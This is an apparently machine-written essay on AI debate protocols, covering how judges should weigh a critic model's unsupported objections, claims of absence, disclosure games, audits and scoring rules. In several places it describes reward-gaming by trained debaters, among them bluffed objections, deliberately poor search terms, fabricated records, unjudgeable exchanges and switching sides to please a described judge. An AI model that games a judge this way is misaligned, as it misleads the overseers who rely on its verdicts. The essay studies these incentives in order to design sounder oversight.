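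A critic could also fill its record with easy checks that were bound to pass, just as it could manufacture an objection. Requiring at least one test that the proposer had not supplied would make this harder and would also push the critic beyond the proposer's framing. Requiring a record adds more work where most answers are correct, because the critic then has to produce one for most of its verdicts. No published experiment appears to have required such a record in a debate before a judge.

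## When no evidence can be produced

A critic can have a true objection and no witness to attach to it. The right response depends on why the witness is missing.

| Why there is no witness | Example | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is that something is absent | The paper reports no test on new data | A record of the search |
| The evidence is private or costly to gather | A faulty machine produced the reported speeds, and only the proposer has the logs | Disclosure by the proposer, or an audit |
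| The objection is a forecast or a value judgement | The policy will raise rents, or is not worth its cost | A probability to score later, or a person's decision |
| The answer has no fault | The critic's suspicion is mistaken | Nothing, because the critic should concede |

There are also faults that exist but that nobody can locate, for which prover-estimator debate substitutes probabilities.

All of these look to the judge like an objection with no basis. A critic rewarded for winning will also tend to claim whichever excuse requires the least proof. A rule can limit this by making the critic state what evidence would settle the objection and why it cannot supply that evidence. If the critic names the proposer's logs for this run, for example, someone can at least check whether those logs exist.

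### Showing that something is missing

One counterexample refutes a general claim, as n = 0 refuted the claim that the grid program works for every n. A claim that something is absent is also general. If a critic objects that a paper reports no test on new data, it is claiming that no passage in the paper describes one. The proposer can refute this by quoting one such passage, but the critic can support it only by showing that it looked everywhere the test could be described.

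*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) argues that failing to find something justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence completely covers the scope it describes and that scope includes everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and a list of titles does not contain the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it shows only the top 20 search results, or is a complete index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

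Min and colleagues tested models from three families on 2,500 pairs of invented cases. The two cases in a pair had the same question and facts and differed only in what the evidence covered. The models often treated a partial search as a complete one, especially when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete. When the models had to report the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and their conclusion separately, they usually first went wrong in describing the coverage. A judge should therefore not rely on a critic's own account of how thoroughly it searched.

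A program can keep that account instead. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an agent has left an obligation unfulfilled. It certifies that fulfilment is absent only after every page of the supplied record has been fully reviewed and none shows it. The certificate covers only that record, so the agent may still have fulfilled the obligation through an unrecorded channel.

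Searches can also fail without anyone noticing. If a database times out, the critic gets no results, just as it would if the database contained nothing relevant. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends giving each required item one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. Only an empty match can count as evidence of absence, and only if the source's coverage is good enough.

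Some fact-checking systems never treat a lack of evidence for a claim as proof that it is false. The checker in *LLMpedia* (2026), which examines encyclopedia articles written by a language model, must label a claim "insufficient" when the evidence does not mention it, and may label it "refuted" only when a passage contradicts it. Without this rule, a judge would count many unverified claims as false. The rule suits claims about the world, because no set of retrieved pages covers everything, but it would be too strict for claims that a document omits something, because the document's full text is enough to show what is missing.

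### Judges that overlook omissions

Language models are much worse at noticing what a text leaves out than at finding errors in what it contains. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They took notes that matched the transcript and made 500 flawed copies, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Eight designs of model judge then scored the originals and the copies. Guessing would rank the flawed copy below the original 50% of the time. The judges did so in 79–94% of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission.

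Fox and colleagues tried different wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation. These changed how readily the judges complained, but did not make the complaints usefully more accurate. Listing the facts the transcript establishes and then checking the note for each one worked better. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version, which used a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most of the notes with omissions.

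The improvement suggests that a critic should name the missing item when it objects to an omission. "The patient reported a penicillin allergy, and the note does not mention it" gives the judge one item to look for, whereas "The note is incomplete" leaves the judge with the open question that models answer badly. The critic can also quote the transcript to prove that the allergy belongs in the note, so the only claim it can't support with a quotation is that the note omits it.

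This works only if some other text establishes what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find deleted passages when given both the original document and the shortened one. It acknowledges that missing evidence and omitted reasoning steps are subtler. A critic that objects to a missing step in a proof has no complete original to compare the proof with, so it must argue that the proof needs the step.

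### Different standards for refuting and upholding

The rule in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, by Xuanyou Liu and colleagues, has separate requirements for each outcome. The checking model, Grok 4.5, receives a reviewer's criticism and the full paper, and chooses one of five verdicts:

- Refuted: the paper contains what the reviewer called missing, or contradicts the reviewer. This verdict requires a verified quotation of at least eight words.
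- Valid: the paper lacks what the reviewer called missing. The model must list at least three terms that it searched for, such as synonyms, abbreviations or section names.
- Partial: the paper has something related that does not fully answer the criticism.
- Out of scope: the text of the paper cannot settle the matter.
- Unclear: the model cannot tell.

The instructions tell the model to choose "unclear" when it is unsure and never to guess that a criticism is refuted. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 7,747 claims that reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who write the decisions) made about 101 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference.

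| Type of claim | Number | Upheld | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and requests that the paper can settle | 5,527 | 34.1% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| Evaluations, such as a complaint that a method is incremental | 1,776 | 13.9% | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| Claims that only other work or the world can settle | 444 | 24.3% | 8.8% | 66.9% |

Even among the most checkable claims, nearly half got no clear verdict. A rule that rejected everything short of "valid" would discard all of these, though some are certainly correct. The model can uphold only claims that something is missing, because a search cannot show that a table entry is wrong or that a proof step does not follow. A reviewer who correctly reports such an error gets "partial" or "unclear" at best. An evidence rule that covers both types of objection needs another way to uphold reports of errors, such as recalculating the table entry.

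The 18.2% is also an imperfect estimate of how often reviewers are wrong, because the model read the final versions of accepted papers, whereas the reviewers had read the original submissions. Authors may have added a missing experiment because a reviewer asked for it, and the model would then have marked the request as refuted. Of the 1,164 refuted claims, 89.1% depended on something being missing, so this problem could affect most of them. A debate record should include the exact version of the answer that the critic saw.

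Liu and colleagues tested the checker by rewriting 25 sentences from one paper as complaints that the paper omits their content. The checker had to refute each complaint for that paper and uphold it for an unrelated one, and it got 48 of the 50 verdicts right. An unrelated paper is an easy case, because it is harder to decide whether a paper lacks something when it discusses something closely related.

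Listing three search terms shows some effort but does not establish coverage in Min and colleagues' sense. An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Searches for "ablation", "ablation study" and "ablated" would miss a passage that says "we removed each component in turn". Grok had no incentive to choose bad terms, but a critic trained to win would. Letting the proposer add terms would make this tactic harder, as would allowing a rebuttal, since the proposer wrote the answer and needs only one quotation from it to refute a claim of absence. A light burden of proof for such claims is therefore safer in a debate with replies than in a one-shot critique.

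Agreement among reviewers could not replace checking their claims. Each paper had two separate committees, and claims that both made were upheld and refuted at almost the same rates as claims that only one made. Yet area chairs relied heavily on agreement, repeating 56.5% of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised and 5.7% of those that one reviewer had raised. When a single reviewer had raised an issue, area chairs repeated it about 5% of the time, whether it was upheld or refuted.

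### Grading the evidence

An objection can also keep some of its force when the evidence is weak. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing papers that divides each paper into short passages, searches the literature for evidence about each one, and labels what it finds. The label determines what the reviewing model may do next.

| Evidence found | What the reviewer does |
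|---|---|
| Strong, supports the passage | Checks whether the paper uses the evidence properly and overstates nothing |
| Strong, refutes the passage | Points out the conflict |
| Weak, such as a title or abstract | Asks a question and avoids a firm factual judgement |
| None | Examines the paper's own methods, experiments and consistency |
| Not verifiable from literature | Comments on structure, clarity and readability |

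An objection can survive this process without outside evidence, but the critic must still point to a place in the paper and give reasons. A doubt based on weak evidence becomes a question. In a debate, such a question would not be enough to reject an answer, but the proposer would have to address it.

Qiu and colleagues then used this system's reasoning and reviews to train a smaller model, giving less weight to examples with weak or missing evidence. Three language models rated from 1 to 10 how well the reviews were grounded in evidence. The small model scored 8.15, compared with 7.16 when trained without the labels and 7.82 when trained without the weighting. Removing both the search and the labels from the original system lowered its score from 8.35 to 6.88.

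These ratings may partly reflect how well supported the reviews look. When people checked the factual claims in reviews of 50 papers, they found support for 82.3% of the original system's claims and 74.6% of the small model's. About a quarter of the small model's claims lacked support, even though it had learned from labelled evidence. A critic must not assign these labels to its own evidence in a debate, because it would gain from calling all of it strong.

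### What silence tells a judge

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one party can prove certain facts and another has to interpret its silence. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. Those with the best goods will prove it. Buyers then infer that the remaining goods are worse and offer less for them, which gives the sellers of the next best goods a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from proving their quality. Economists call this process unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981.

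Unravelling stops if a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains. Silence might then mean that the sender has bad news or no evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studied this problem for company managers who are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. When disclosure is costly, senders whose news is only moderately good also keep quiet, according to the summary of this work in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026).

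The same reasoning shows how far a critic's silence should reassure a judge. Let f be the share of answers that are faulty and e the share of faults for which evidence exists. If the critic shows evidence whenever it has any, the chance that an answer is faulty after the critic stays silent is

P(fault | silence) = f(1 − e) / (1 − fe).

The table applies this to 100 answers, 30 of them faulty.

| Faults with evidence | Answers with no evidence shown | Faulty among them | Chance of a fault |
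|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 85 | 15 | 18% |
| One in ten | 97 | 27 | 28% |

In the last row, the judge learns almost nothing from the critic's silence, because the chance of a fault was 30% to begin with. The chance of a fault after silence also depends on the critic's ability. If evidence exists for half the faults but the critic finds it only 60% of the time, that chance is 23%. A judge therefore needs an estimate of how often the critic finds evidence for real faults, and testing the critic on answers with known faults could provide one. The estimate should be for the same type of task, because silence about a short program that the critic could run is much more reassuring than silence about a ten-year forecast.

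The judge may learn no more from an unsupported objection than from silence. If the critic has learned to object to every answer, an objection without evidence leaves the chance of a fault at 18% (second row), the same as if the critic had not objected.

### The professor and the dean

Silence from the proposer can mean something different, because the proposer may be hiding evidence against its own answer. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, working paper 2015, final version 2017) illustrates this with a professor negotiating a salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news, such as a rejection, and are worth 30.

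Professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean cannot tell them from professors who have nothing to show. The best salary for a silent professor is the average for these two groups:

(0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

Ignoring the silence would mean paying 60, and treating it as an admission of bad news would mean paying 30. A judge should likewise lower its confidence when a proposer cannot produce its logs, by an amount that depends on how often honest proposers lack them.

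The dean does no better by announcing a salary policy in advance. To make professors reveal bad news, the policy would have to pay more for bad news than for silence, even though silent professors who have no evidence are worth more than professors with bad news. Hart and colleagues prove that committing to a policy brings no advantage in a class of such games. In these games, the sender always wants a higher reward, can reveal all or part of its evidence, and slightly prefers telling the whole truth when doing so does not lower its reward. They conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, which the American right to remain silent forbids.

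The result applies to a judge interpreting evidence that the models already have, but not to the designer of a training run, who also wants the models to look for evidence. A reward announced in advance can change how hard they search, an effect the example leaves out because the professor does not search.

People do not always draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Recchia and colleagues' volunteers made a related mistake when they treated their failure to find a contradiction as support for the model's answer. A protocol could calculate the effect of silence from measured rates and show the judge the result.

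### Deciding without a witness

A designer still has several options for handling an objection without evidence. In the earlier example, where half the faults have evidence, 85 answers have no evidence against them, and 15 of these are faulty.

**Accepting the objection at reduced weight.** Suppose the critic voices a suspicion about 9 of the 15 faulty answers and 7 of the 70 correct ones. A suspicion then raises the chance of a fault from 18% to 9/16, or 56%. But if the critic gets any reward for voicing suspicions, it will learn to voice one about every answer, and the chance will fall back to 18%. The designer would therefore have to keep re-estimating the weight during training. The weight should also apply to the critic's objections as a whole, because otherwise ten weak objections could count as much as one strong one.

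**Moving the burden to the proposer.** The rule can require the proposer to make its answer checkable, for instance by keeping logs or citing a source for each figure. This suits private evidence, which the proposer already has. Marro and colleagues' obscurity claims work similarly for missing steps. If 63 of the 70 correct answers and 3 of the 15 faulty ones could meet the requirement, the share of faulty answers among those accepted would fall from 18% to under 5%, but 7 correct answers would be rejected. The critic can abuse the rule by always asking for more detail, so the designer has to decide in advance what the proposer must provide. The proposer can also fabricate records, or learn to give only answers that are easy to document.

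An auditor can investigate a random sample of unsupported objections with much more time than the judge has. An auditor who always finds the truth and examines one objection in ten deters bluffs as well as a checker that catches one bluff in ten. If the judge falls for 40% of the bluffs that escape, the penalty for a false objection must again exceed 3.6 times the reward for a successful one. Unlike an imperfect checker, this auditor never penalises a true objection. If the number of audits is fixed, a critic can still reduce the chance that each objection is audited by objecting more often. Ten audits cover a tenth of 100 objections but only a hundredth of 1,000, in which case the penalty would have to exceed 39.6 times the reward. A limit on the number of objections prevents this. The critic might also favour objections that even the auditor cannot settle, so an unresolved objection should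 not count as a success.

**Scoring probabilities against later outcomes.** For a forecast, the critic can state a probability q and later receive a penalty of (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The critic minimises its expected penalty by reporting its true belief. If it thinks an event is 70% likely, it expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. The score should apply to the critic's own probability, not the judge's verdict, because a score based on the verdict would also depend on how persuasive the critic is. Kenton and colleagues' critic made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

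These scores reward honest forecasts only if the critic cannot choose easy questions or influence the outcome. A contest that rewards only the best forecaster also encourages extreme guesses. Some outcomes arrive years too late for training. Others never arrive, because a plan that the judge rejects usually produces no result.

**Withholding a verdict.** Suppose approving a faulty answer costs 10, rejecting a correct one costs 5, and leaving the matter open costs 1. Approval is then best when the chance of a fault is below 10%, rejection when it is above 80%, and no verdict in between. At 18%, the judge should leave the matter open. If an open case cost 2, the judge should approve the answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes three ways to leave a case open, which require different next steps:

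- Abstain when the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and name what is missing.
- Escalate when an accountable person should decide.
- Clarify when the question itself is ambiguous.

Training can also teach models to aim for an open verdict. If an open verdict gives each model half the reward for a win, a proposer with a weak answer gains by making the exchange impossible to judge, and so does a critic facing a correct answer. Giving neither model a reward removes that gain, but then correct answers that nobody can verify also go unrewarded, and the proposer learns to avoid them. A judge scored only on the cases it decides will leave the hard ones open, so researchers should report the share of cases decided along with the accuracy.

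An audit is useful when evidence exists but is expensive to obtain, and wastes money when the objection is a value judgement. Scoring helps with forecasts that resolve soon. For most other unsupported objections, giving them less weight seems the best default while the critic is untrained, because its suspicions still carry information. Once training rewards the critic for winning, its suspicions stop being informative unless false ones are penalized.

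### Questions without a right answer

Disagreement alone does not make a question a matter of values. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims that people disagree about but that have accepted answers, such as claims about COVID-19. The experimenters could therefore measure accuracy, which was 70.1% for human judges after a debate and 78.5% for models given the profiles of human judges. Carro and colleagues could also measure accuracy in their 2026 experiment, because one statement in each pair was true.

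In an earlier experiment, the same group tested debate on questions without right answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. The group asked four models for their positions several times, with varied wording, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

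Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge as someone who disagreed with its position, and could then choose which side to defend. The models frequently switched to the side the described judge would prefer, but rarely switched without a description. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and never played the part described, so the models were adapting only to the description. On a value question, a critic's objection or concession may therefore reflect what it expects the judge to think. Hiding information about the judge from the critic would reduce this effect.

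When the two sides spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. A proposer can't answer an objection made in the last turn unless it gets a rebuttal. A program may still be able to check the objection if it is factual, but not if it is moral.

The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models argued for it. Agreement between its verdicts was 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in debates with alternating turns and 84.5% with simultaneous turns. If these figures are the average share of verdicts for the more popular side, a judge deciding by coin toss would have scored about 58–64%. Carro and colleagues attribute the consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. Another explanation is that one side had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were not very ambiguous. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a standard for the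 right verdict.

Models were more persuasive when they defended their own position. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which position the debating model held, it tended to prefer the arguments against that position. It judged them clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to cite more evidence and examples. A rule that rewarded the amount of evidence might therefore favour the side the model considers wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may behave differently.

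An evidence rule can still apply to the factual part of such a dispute. Suppose a critic objects that a housing policy will displace 2,000 tenants and that cheaper homes don't justify this. The critic must support the number with a source or a forecast that someone can score, and the proposer can contest it in the usual way. The person responsible for the policy should decide whether cheaper homes justify the displacement. A model acting as judge should refer that question to them without counting it as a win for either side.
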